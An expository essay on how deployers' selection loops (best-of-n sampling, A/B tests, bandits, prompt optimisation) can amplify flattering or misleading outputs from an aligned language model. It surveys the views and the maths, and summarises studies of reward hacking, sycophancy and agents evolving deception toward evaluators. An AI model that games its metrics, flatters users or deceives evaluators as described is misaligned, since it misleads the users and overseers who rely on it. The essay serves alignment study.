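# Selection pressure from deployment loops around an aligned model

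## How deployers select among a model's outputs

A language model writes by sampling, so the same question usually gets a different answer each time. A company that builds a product on the model can generate several answers, score them on a metric the business cares about, and show the user only the one that scores highest. It can also choose between versions of the model, or between sets of instructions for it, in the same way. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, want to know whether a model that is honest and safe by itself still gives users honest and safe answers once a company selects its outputs this way.

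An online shop might run its chat assistant on a language model rented from an AI company. When a customer asks whether a cheap tent will do for a week in the Scottish Highlands in October, the shop's software has the model generate sixteen draft replies. Most say that it is a summer tent and will not hold up in an autumn gale, but one says that it is ready for anything. A second, smaller model, which the shop has trained on past chats to predict whether a reply will lead to a sale, scores every draft, and the customer receives only the one with the highest score. The shop selects the reply in this way without writing any of the drafts or modifying the rented model.

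### Roles and terms

The provider is the organisation that trains and supplies a model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it in front of users. The deployer also runs the selection loop, which is any process outside the model that generates alternatives, scores them and keeps the winners. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which OpenAI was the provider and Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, was the deployer. Nextdoor used ChatGPT to write subject lines for its notification emails, then used its own model, trained on its users' clicks, to decide which subject line to send. Some companies hold both roles, as OpenAI does with the ChatGPT app.

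A model is aligned, in the usual sense, through a second stage of training. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes how the developer first trains the model on text from the web, then trains it further to make its outputs helpful, honest and harmless. This gives the model a tendency to produce such outputs, but it can still occasionally produce a misleading draft, and a deployer that samples sixteen drafts has sixteen chances of getting one.

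The metric is the number that a loop maximises. It is meant to stand for the true value, which includes honesty and the user's interest. In the shop, the metric is the predicted chance of a sale, and the true value is something like a customer who has heard the truth about the tent and bought the right one, or none. Nobody can measure that for sixteen drafts while the customer waits. OpenAI explains in a post on the mathematics of this problem that people have to check carefully how helpful or accurate an answer is, so developers train a reward model to predict people's judgements and optimise the predictions instead.

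In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the metric the proxy reward and the true value the true reward, and they assume that every reward model is imperfect. The shop's and Nextdoor's reward models are a step further from the true value than the ones OpenAI had in mind, because they predict what people will do (buy or click) rather than how good people will judge an answer to be. When a loop optimizes a metric hard enough, the link between the metric and the true value can weaken or even reverse, which is a Goodhart effect.

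Selection pressure is how far a loop moves the delivered answers away from what the model would have produced without selection. The standard measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is expressed here in units called nats. It is zero when the distributions match and grows as the delivered answers include more that the model alone would rarely write. OpenAI gives a simple case in which software keeps redrawing until it gets a certain kind of answer. The divergence is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes that kind of answer in a single draw. If the model writes it one time in ten, the divergence is about 2.3 nats.

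### Four selection loops

Deployers use four main loops, which work on very different timescales.

| Loop | What varies | What the deployer scores | How often the loop chooses | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n sampling | Drafts of a single answer | Each draft, usually with a reward model | At each request | Model, prompt and reward model |
| A/B test | Whole versions of the product | The behaviour of the users who got each version | Once, after days or weeks | Each version, while the test runs |
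| Bandit | Options on a list, such as messages or prompts | Users' response to each option | Again and again, after each user or batch | The model and, usually, the list |
| Automatic prompt optimisation | The wording of the prompt | The outputs that each prompt leads to | Once a round, over many rounds | The model's weights |

The tent shop uses best-of-n sampling, with n equal to 16. The software draws n answers independently from the same model under the same prompt, scores each one, and delivers the one with the highest score. Khalaf and colleagues also describe soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random but favors those with higher scores. A single setting controls how strongly it favors them, from equal odds for every answer to strict best-of-n.

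Some candidates can come from outside the model. Nextdoor compared two subject lines per post, one written by ChatGPT and the other taken from the post's opening words. It emailed each post about 600 times on average, so its engineers stored the winning line and reused it instead of choosing again for each recipient. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, chooses among more candidates. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that drafts notifications for a video in several styles, such as suspense or practical advice, and a reward model that picks one. The reward model was trained on which of two notifications for the same video drew more clicks.

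An A/B test compares whole versions of a product. The deployer randomly assigns users to the current version or a candidate, compares the two groups on the metric, and ships the winner to everyone. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports tests of a new model for Copilot, a programming assistant, against the model then in production. Most of the tests ran for at least seven days, and the shortest ran for five. The team also tracked guardrail metrics, which are secondary measures that must not get worse for a version to win. An early configuration did worse on the suggestions that programmers accepted, so the team did more training to address the decline.

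An A/B test holds each version constant, but not what users ask of it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows with an invented example how much this can matter. Two models draft emails, and a draft succeeds if it is usable, which the platform infers from whether the user copies it. Both models succeed on 90% of routine requests. The newer one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests, compared with 30% for the older one, and its routine drafts are more often excellent. Users who get an excellent draft come back with a more difficult request, so in the second of two rounds the newer model faces mostly difficult requests. Over both rounds it scores about 81%, compared with about 87% for the older model, and loses the test despite being at least as good on every type of request.

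A bandit algorithm tries several options and, while the test is still running, shifts traffic toward the ones that score best. The name comes from a gambler deciding which slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play. A common method is Thompson sampling, which keeps an estimate of how well each option does and how uncertain that estimate is. Before each choice, it draws one plausible value for every option and picks the option with the highest draw. It therefore picks options with a good record often, and still tests options with little data now and then.

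Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, used this method in one condition of a 30-day exercise study. Each day the bandit chose one of four types of message, such as one stressing the gains from exercise or one comparing the participant with other people. It did not control the wording, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The participant's response then informed the bandit's next choice.

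In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), Lee, Samson and colleagues at Meta had a fixed language model rewrite promotional emails, guided by a ranking model trained on old A/B tests. After human review, they sent 40 rewritten emails and 10 by human writers to 5.1 million recipients in three batches. They divided the first batch equally among the 50 emails. In each later batch, they sent an email to more recipients if it was more likely to have the best open rate. Deployers can also select among prompts. *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB* (2026) uses a bandit algorithm to choose between prompts that have already worked and newly generated ones.

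*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) defines automatic prompt optimisation as a search for effective prompts that keeps the model's weights fixed. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds.) The search generates new prompts as it runs. One well-known method is *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The optimiser runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks and collects the transcripts, scores and any written feedback, such as error messages. A language model uses these to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt outperforms the previous one on the batch, the optimiser adds it to a pool of candidates and tests it on a larger set of tasks. The search continues from this pool until the budget runs out. To avoid getting stuck, the method builds on prompts that perform best on particular tasks, not only the one with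 the best average.

The tasks in GEPA mostly have checkable answers, as in mathematics. A deployer can instead use the behavior of live users to choose between prompts. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAGE* with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. In each cycle, software agents studied recent conversations and wrote new versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Clinicians reviewed the new versions, and one to three went into an A/B test against the current prompt for about 48 hours. The metric was next-day retention, the share of users who came back the following day. A winning prompt became the starting point for the next cycle, and the company ran eight cycles.

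The loops combine easily, as Ash shows. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) proposes a pipeline in which a model drafts four to eight notifications, a filter removes those with unsupported claims or banned content, a reward model ranks the rest, and a bandit algorithm chooses when to send the top-ranked one.

### Selecting outputs and training on them

None of these loops changes a model's weights. (The candidate in an A/B test may be a newly trained model, but the test only decides whether it ships.) If the tent shop switches its scorer off, customers will again get the model's ordinary first drafts. The shop could instead train the model on the best-selling replies, which would change the model's tendencies even with no scorer running. Storing a loop's winners in the model's memory, prompt or weights, so that later outputs start from them, is called write-back. Training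 on winners is its most lasting form. The repeated cycles on Ash are also write-back, into the prompt.

Nextdoor sent users the subject lines its reward model picked and separately experimented with training a generator on the lines users had preferred. Kuaishou's engineers held back from reinforcement learning, which would train the generator to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, because clicks jump when a notification names a pop idol or gives a number. Bie and colleagues warn that a generator trained on that signal can learn to add such details whether or not the video supports them. They give no measurements of the effect, but the reasoning is sound. When their reward model is used only for selection, it presumably still favours drafts that name an idol, but it can only choose among drafts the generator has already written. Kuaishou did not fully separate selection from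 training, though, because it had trained the generator on past notifications and given extra weight to those with high click rates.

Selection can outperform reinforcement learning even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, its early system for answering questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers worked better than using the version trained with reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues found that rewriting prompts beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average across six tasks, with far fewer trial runs.

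### What "alignment survives" can mean

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that a deployed system's behaviour depends on the weights, the software around them and the setting. It gives a hypothetical example of two medical products built on identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the model alone can detect this difference in behaviour. The surrounding software makes the second product safer. A selection loop is also surrounding software, and it can make a product safer or less safe.

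The claim that a model's alignment survives selection is ambiguous. It can mean that the model's weights, and the dispositions that come with them, have not changed. This is true by construction if the loop doesn't update the weights. Most safety testing addresses this version of the claim, since companies try to provoke bad behaviour from a model before they release it. *AI safety is not a model property* traces this habit to the field's seldom-stated assumption that safety belongs to the model. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight through which it acts. If a loop picks bad answers from a sound model, the failure is of the second kind.

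The claim can also mean that the answers users receive are as honest and safe as before. Suppose that one draft in twenty oversells the tent, and that the shop's reward model always gives such a draft the top score. With sixteen independent drafts per question, more than half of the customers will read that a summer tent is suitable for any weather. Because the weights haven't changed, the provider could rerun all its tests on the model and find the same rate of one in twenty that it found at release. The effects on users are worse too, since some of those customers will then get wet camping in the Highlands.

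Something similar happened with Slingshot AI's chatbot, Ash. In the fourth cycle, a candidate prompt written to make Ash briefer produced sycophantic messages (ones that flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests) 13.78% of the time, compared with 2.72% for the current prompt. The candidate's retention figure was acceptable, and Slingshot AI rejected it only because the company measured sycophancy separately and barred any prompt that increased it. Selecting for retention doesn't always favour sycophancy, though. The next cycle's winner, a change labelled "Honest over agreeable", raised measured retention by about 5%.

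Finally, the claim can mean that users end up as well off as before, and this can fail even when every delivered answer is true. Suppose the shop adds a filter that removes false drafts. The remaining drafts still differ in emphasis, and the one that sells the most tents may open with the tent's low weight and easy pitching and leave the wind rating to the last line. That draft would pass a fact-check, but the customer would still buy the wrong tent. These effects are also the hardest for a deployer to see. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they ultimately care about whether users' symptoms improve, but that this is too costly and slow to measure in a loop that picks a winner every two days. They optimise retention instead, and defend this by citing a study of Ash users in which heavier use was associated with larger improvements in depression scores.

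## Three views on whether alignment survives selection

Researchers disagree about how far selection can undo a model's good behaviour. The model view holds that the model limits the damage, because a loop can only deliver what the model writes. The optimiser view treats the loop itself as an optimiser, which finds and multiplies whatever raises the metric. The system view holds that alignment belongs to the whole deployed system, so the outcome depends on who chooses the metric and what checks constrain them. Most people who hold these views were writing about training, evaluation or regulation rather than selection loops, so their arguments need some adapting, and several of them would probably accept parts of more than one view.

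### The model view

The model view assumes that a loop that only selects can't deliver anything the model hasn't written, and that a well-aligned model seldom writes anything bad. It also assumes that selecting outputs by score, unlike training on the score, preserves any existing link between high scores and good answers. If all three assumptions hold, users get answers much like the model's ordinary ones, but with higher scores.

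The idea comes partly from older work on restraining optimisers. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer". An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may take a bizarre one that its designers forgot to rule out. A quantilizer instead starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from the best 10%. Its expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, because no action becomes more than ten times as likely. An aligned language model could serve as the trusted distribution if ten times the expected harm of its ordinary drafts would be tolerable.

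Matt MacDermott defends the premise about training in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, but 90% of the ideas produce a misaligned one. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. However, a tiny change to a misaligned model's weights would let it pass.

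If the developers penalise failing the test during training, training will probably just make that tiny change. The models then pass, and about 10% of them are aligned, as before. The developers could instead leave the test out of training, discard any model that fails it, and try another idea until a model passes. That model has a 50% chance of being aligned, because out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first one who can do it probably speaks French. Bob advertises the prize and the sentence on a poster, so the first person to walk past uses ChatGPT to translate it.

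Training on a test can sometimes be the better choice. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test, multiplied by how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test can make it useless for telling the two apart and still raise the odds before the test. If training led to 60% of models being aligned, 60% of passing models would be aligned even with a useless test, which is better than MacDermott's 50%.

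Best-of-n sampling resembles Alice's method because the model writes its drafts without seeing the scores. Automatic prompt optimisation is closer to Bob's, because the optimiser writes each new prompt in response to the scores. Deployers also tend to choose the highest-scoring result, whereas MacDermott's developers stop at the first one that passes.

The biggest difference is that MacDermott's test favours aligned models nine to one, while a sales metric may favour misleading drafts. Suppose that 5% of the tent shop's drafts are misleading, and that 90% of those clear some threshold on predicted sales, compared with 10% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 45 misleading ones and 95 honest ones get through. If the shop sends customers a random draft from those, nearly a third of the replies they read will be misleading. Filtering preserves the link between score and quality, but that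 doesn't help if worse drafts score higher.

David Dalrymple (davidad) had made a related argument in a comment on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, a 2022 post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters make systematic errors, such as preferring an impressive-looking fabrication to "I don't know". But ordinary text that looks well reasoned also tends to be coherent and consistent with other facts, and a model trained to predict text learns that correlation. Dalrymple argued that reinforcement learning pushes the model to break the correlation, while filtering finished outputs preserves it.

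Sam Marks offered a toy model of how this could happen. In it, a language model blends the outputs of three internal parts. One produces text that is both true and persuasive, one produces text that is only true, and one produces text that is only persuasive. If the parts have equal weight and vary equally, selecting an output that is one point more persuasive also gains half a point of truth on average, because some of the extra persuasiveness comes from the part that supplies both. But reinforcement learning can change the weights. If the purely persuasive part is the most persuasive, it ends up with all the weight, and truth drops to zero.

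Marks doubted that the example explains much, since Goodhart effects also occur with best-of-n sampling and the toy model doesn't produce them there. Buck saw no particular reason to think reinforcement learning is worse than best-of-n sampling. Developers usually penalise the trained model for moving away from the original, and the ideal result is then the original distribution, reweighted toward answers that raters like. Which of the two methods misleads more at a given score depends on the joint distribution of scores and true value. Erik Jenner suspected that filtering only looks safer because nobody filters hard enough to match a fine-tuned model's scores. Jenner later came to think reinforcement learning is somewhat worse, but still thought the amount of selection pressure people apply matters most.

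A commenter called LawrenceC gave an example that favours filtering. In it, a million ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence scores 100,000. A filter that picks at random among sentences scoring above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries. A model trained to maximise the score is likely to output it over and over. Best-of-n sampling picks it whenever it is among the n random draws, which happens about 16 times in a million with 16 draws and well over half the time with a million draws.

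Theory on best-of-n sampling also supports the model view. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge the method by win rate, how often the selected answer is truly better than an ordinary one, with ties counting half. Earlier work judged it by average true reward and found it suboptimal, but Sriraman and Block reply that developers rarely observe that number, because people mostly compare answers in pairs. They prove that best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, as long as the reward model mostly agrees with the true reward about which of two typical answers is better. Too large an n still leads to reward hacking, and they propose a variant that provably avoids this.

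The agreement condition matters a lot for a deployer that optimises clicks or sales, because the proof doesn't help if the reward model scores misleading answers higher. Win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A method that gives slightly better answers 95% of the time and dangerous ones the other 5% would have an excellent win rate.

### The optimiser view

A selection loop will tend to raise its metric even if no part of it is clever or has a goal. An A/B test works like a crude form of evolution, in which proposed changes are mutations and only those that do well on the metric survive. People who hold the optimiser view add that every metric has errors, that some errors favour deceptive or flattering outputs, and that competition puts a deployer that holds back at a disadvantage. They conclude that the loop will find such outputs and deliver more of them, however rarely the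 model writes them.

Khalaf and colleagues explain why a reward model's errors matter more as selection gets stronger. They compare best-of-n sampling to an auction in which every bidder estimates what an item is worth. The winner has usually overestimated and so pays too much, which is known as the winner's curse. Similarly, the highest-scoring draft is likely to be one that the reward model overrates, and drawing more drafts makes a large overestimate more likely. Khalaf and colleagues still expect moderate selection to improve answers at first in many cases, and they offer a method for finding when to stop.

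The winner's curse would apply even if the errors were random. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) gives an economic reason to expect errors that favour deception. A company profits from a more persuasive sales pitch. If the pitch misleads, the public usually bears the harm, and the company pays only if a court finds it liable. El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom in which companies sacrifice safety for performance. When they optimised models for simulated customers, voters and social media users, harmful behaviour increased in nine out of ten cases. But they trained the models on the winning messages, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm selection alone would have done.

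Some writers extend the argument to populations of AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists, among possible selection pressures, developers and users discarding models that perform poorly after release. It describes training as the most salient pressure today and such replacement as one that could matter more in future. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. If an AI's success is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving evaluators, and the two evolve independently, then evolution increases both. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, since deception in this model has only benefits. That assumption no longer holds if a deployer rejects deceptive candidates.

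*Evolving Deception* (2026) tests the idea in a simulated contest where AI agents bid for work and revise their strategies after each round. The agents came to rely on deception, which won bids without any improvement in their abilities, and the deceptive strategies carried over to new tasks better than honest ones. The agents also increasingly justified or played down their dishonesty. This supports the optimiser view for loops in which agents learn from winning, but it is weaker evidence about loops that draw fresh drafts from an unchanged model each time.

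*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to using the evolutionary argument to predict that AI systems will seek power. Natural selection made animals selfish because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI for being useful, which favours submissive or even sycophantic systems over ones that try to dominate their users. This is some reason to doubt a takeover, but it means selection can still favour sycophancy, which is most of the concern about selection loops. A chatbot that tells users whatever they want to hear may score very well on retention, even if it doesn't want anything.

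### The system view

People who hold the system view object to how the other two camps frame the question. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who gave the example of two medical products built on identical weights, sum up their position as B = f(M, S, C), where B is the behaviour, M the weights, S the surrounding software and C the context, including the users and the oversight. The deployer controls much of S and C, and the metric usually reflects the deployer's aims, so whether alignment survives depends partly on the deployer.

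This way of thinking is standard in other industries. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Frontier AI safety researchers mostly ask whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, regardless of which product uses it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model often lacks the information it needs to behave safely. A phishing email can read exactly like an ordinary work email, and the harm is in a linked page that the model never sees. They were writing mainly about misuse and say the argument applies less strongly to reward hacking. But it fits selection loops fairly well, since a model that writes sixteen drafts isn't normally told which one the customer will receive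 or why.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on where metrics come from. An AI that perfectly follows its operator's intentions can still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's interests. The paper describes how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommender system, then daily active users for the company, and quarterly revenue for the market. Records of behaviour can't show whether someone keeps scrolling because it is worthwhile or because they feel compelled to. Edelman and colleagues want to replace such metrics with richer models of what people value, but admit that these are still mostly theoretical.

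Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes the most general version of the argument, that alignment doesn't carry over from parts to wholes. As evidence, Großmann cites a study in which groups of agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethics. The agents ran on models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Großmann acknowledges that the study didn't establish that the individual agents were fully aligned, so it is suggestive at best.

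The system view could become impossible to refute, and so predict nothing, if every bad outcome counts as a failure of the system's alignment. Großmann makes this criticism of the word "misalignment" in general, and recommends judging a system against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. The tent shop could do this by deciding, before it turns on its scorer, what share of misleading replies it will accept.

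Even on the system view, the model still matters. Vishwarupe and colleagues tried four setups on three leading models and found that the same instructions for helping users check answers raised one model's score to the maximum and had no effect on another's. Cullen O'Keefe argues in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that people have to work out case by case where each one belongs. That seems right for selection loops, because a provider can make misleading drafts rarer, but only the deployer can stop its scorer from favouring the ones that remain.

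### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on six questions.

| Question | Model view | Optimiser view | System view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much pressure do loops apply? | Little, with the numbers of drafts that deployers can afford | A lot, once a loop runs for many rounds | As much as the deployer chooses |
| When does the metric mislead? | Only under very strong selection | Wherever it has errors to exploit, and more so as selection gets stronger | From the start, if it tracks the deployer's interests and not the user's |
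| Do commercial metrics favour deception? | Perhaps, but the model offers few deceptive drafts | Yes, wherever deception sells | It depends on liability and competition |
| Do the effects accumulate? | No, if each request starts afresh | Yes, as winners shape later candidates | Only if the deployer stores winners and nobody checks them |
| Do safeguards hold? | Mostly, since there are few bad drafts to catch | They weaken as the loop finds outputs that pass them | They last only if someone has a reason to keep them when they cost money |
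| Who can see and stop the harm? | Mainly the provider, by testing and improving the model | Whoever compares the metric with independent checks on delivered outputs | The deployer, and outsiders only if they have access and authority |

Selection pressure varies a lot between deployment loops. An A/B test gives one bit of information about each proposed change, whether to ship it, so a company that tests a few changes a month applies quite weak pressure. An automatic prompt optimiser can test many candidates in the same time. Großmann points out that even weak selection can matter at scale, because a failure that happens once in a million answers still happens a thousand times in a billion.

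Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of methods including best-of-n sampling, the true reward can follow only four patterns as selection gets stronger. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The theorem therefore allows a steady rise, although they call it "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". The model view holds only if the true reward is still rising in real loops, and the optimiser view holds only if it is falling in many of them, either after a peak or from the start. The dispute over deception is partly about which pattern commercial metrics produce. If misled customers return their tents and the metric counts returns, a sales loop could favour honesty.

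The most important question may be whether effects accumulate, because the model view's best argument covers only one round of selection from an unchanged model. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each round's winners become the next round's trusted distribution, a tenfold limit per round allows harm to increase up to a hundredfold after two rounds and a thousandfold after three. Harm that starts out very rare could become common within a few rounds.

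Safeguards raise a similar problem, since a filter or second metric also has errors, and a loop can select for outputs that exploit them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria where possible. This could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, though it wouldn't end reward hacking. Objective criteria are easier to apply to code, which can be tested by running it, than to advice about tents.

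A provider that hosts the model may be able to log all sixteen of the tent shop's drafts, but it doesn't see which one the customer received. The customer sees only the winner, and a regulator may see nothing unless it asks. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to treat safety as a property of models partly because it makes liability simple: the developer is responsible only if its guarantees fail. Großmann argues that those who deploy AI agents or provide them with resources should stay identifiable and accountable for the effects. For a selection loop, that would require at least a record of what the deployer's scorer chose and rejected.

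## How far selection can shift what users receive

In best-of-n sampling, selection provably can't make any answer more than n times as likely, which supports the model view. This limit protects well against failures that almost never happen, but poorly against ones that appear in one draft out of twenty. A/B tests, bandits and prompt optimisers don't have this limit.

### The limit on best-of-n sampling

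Suppose the tent shop could arrange every reply the model might write to the customer's question along a line from 0 to 1, ordered from lowest to highest predicted sales, with each reply taking up a length equal to its probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses this picture to work out what best-of-n sampling delivers. Drawing one reply from the model is like picking a random point on the line, so drawing sixteen and keeping the one with the highest predicted sales is like picking sixteen random points and keeping the rightmost.

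A single point lands to the left of position F with probability F, so all sixteen land there with probability F^16. If a reply's stretch runs from E to F, the shop delivers that reply with probability F^16 − E^16, or F^n − E^n for n drafts, assuming no two replies have the same score. Any particular paragraph of text is very unlikely, so its stretch is tiny, and the probability of delivering it is approximately its original probability times n × F^(n−1), where F is the share of the model's output that scores lower.

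Since F can't exceed 1, the multiplier can't exceed n. In their proof about win rates, Sriraman and Block use this limit to show that selection can increase a reward model's average error in judging which of two answers is better, but at most n-fold.

With sixteen drafts, the top-scoring reply becomes 16 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely. Replies below roughly the 83rd percentile become less likely, and the median reply becomes about 2,000 times less likely. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) notes that the multiplier depends on a reply's rank and not on its probability. The size of the score doesn't matter either, so a bizarre reply with an enormous score gets the same boost as one that barely came first.

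The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the delivered answers. The logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log F, and log F averages −1/n among the winners, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers used to treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives each of two possible answers half the time. Selection can at most make it always give the higher-scoring one, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when every individual answer is very unlikely, which is usually the case for paragraphs but not for yes-or-no replies.

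The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of drafts, so best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 drafts to reach 10 nats, according to OpenAI's calculation. Few deployers would pay for that many drafts of a single reply. OpenAI typically reached 10 nats with reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation.

A small divergence can still raise the score a lot. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward any method could reach at a given divergence, on one safety task and one summarisation task. Best-of-n sampling came close to that maximum, while two standard reinforcement-learning methods fell well short.

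A small divergence is not necessarily safe either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely and equally good answers, where the metric wrongly prefers the second. Changing their probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% makes the overrated answer less common, with a divergence of 0.28 nats. Changing them to about 33%, 40% and 27% makes it more common, though the divergence is only 0.013 nats.

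### Common and rare behaviours

Suppose the shop's reward model always scores a flattering reply above an unflattering one, and the model flatters with probability p. The customer gets an unflattering reply only if all n drafts are unflattering, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The shop therefore delivers flattery with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Drafts | Most KL divergence (nats) | A 5% behaviour becomes | A 1% behaviour becomes | A one-in-a-million behaviour becomes |
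| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 19% | 3.9% | 4 in a million |
| 16 | 1.84 | 56% | 15% | 16 in a million |
| 64 | 3.17 | 96% | 47% | 64 in a million |

Selection can make fairly common failures normal, but it leaves very rare ones rare. Alignment training tends to make the worst outputs very unlikely, while mild flattery or overselling may survive in a few percent of drafts. If so, best-of-n sampling mostly multiplies the mild failures. With sixteen drafts, the largest increase in percentage points is for a behaviour that appears in about 17% of drafts, which rises to 95% of the outputs users receive.

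How often a rare failure reaches users depends on how many people use the product. Suppose that one draft in a million tells the customer it is fine to run a stove inside a closed tent, and that the metric scores this draft very highly. A shop that answers 1,000 questions a day would send that reply about once every two months, compared with once every two or three years without selection. A chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day would go from about 100 such replies a day to 1,600. Selection produces the full sixteenfold increase in this severe failure, and the model view is right only in that such replies remain a small share of all answers.

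The limit also applies only to increases in likelihood. Selection can make a bad reply at most n times as likely, but it can almost eliminate a good one. If 80% of drafts warn that the tent won't stand up to a gale, and the reward model always scores drafts without the warning higher, best-of-16 sampling delivers the warning only 2.8% of the time. If half the drafts contain it, customers see it about once in 65,000 replies.

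These figures assume that the metric always ranks one kind of reply highest, but most metrics are probably less consistent. If the flattering 5% of drafts are instead spread evenly over the top half of the ranking, they make up a tenth of the drafts there. Best-of-16 sampling then raises flattery only to about 10%, and further drafts don't raise it. If they are spread evenly over the top tenth, flattery rises to 41% with sixteen drafts and approaches 50% with more.

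The sixteenfold limit applies to each selected reply, so a conversation with five of them can become up to 16^5, or about a million, times as likely. If the model flatters in 5% of drafts, independently each time, five flattering replies in a row would happen in about three in ten million chats without selection. If the metric always scores flattering drafts highest, they would happen in about one chat in eighteen. A single flattering reply may be harmless, but a user who gets five in a row about a bad business plan might act on the plan.

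### The covariance rule

Most traits of an answer are only loosely related to its score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that best-of-n sampling changes a trait's average by exactly n times the trait's covariance with F^(n−1) over the model's ordinary drafts. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low.

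Gentle selection follows a simpler rule. Suppose a loop multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βs), where s is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. β sets the strength of selection, and at zero nothing changes. Khalaf and colleagues explain that this exponential weighting gives the highest average score for a given divergence. Nobody can apply it exactly to a language model, because that would mean scoring every possible answer. But Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-n sampling with a suitably randomised n comes within about 0.007 nats of it when scores are evenly spread.

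If g is the amount of some trait in an answer, its average after weighting is E[g × e^(βs)] / E[e^(βs)], where E means the average over ordinary drafts. When β is small, e^(βs) is roughly 1 + βs. Substituting this and dropping terms in β² gives

new average of g ≈ E[g] + β × (E[gs] − E[g] × E[s]).

The part in brackets is the covariance of the trait with the score, and the trait's average starts to rise at a rate equal to that covariance. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the version for stronger selection, which is the same except that the covariance is calculated over the answers as already weighted by selection, so it can change as selection gets stronger.

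For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average score between answers with the trait and answers without it. If flattering drafts score one point higher and β is 0.5, the rule gives a rise in flattery from 5% to about 7.4%. The exact figure is 8% if all drafts of each kind have the same score. A one-in-a-million behaviour barely becomes more common, because p(1 − p) is then about one in a million. Shapira and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is also close to zero when a model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes, so selection has little effect on a confident model.

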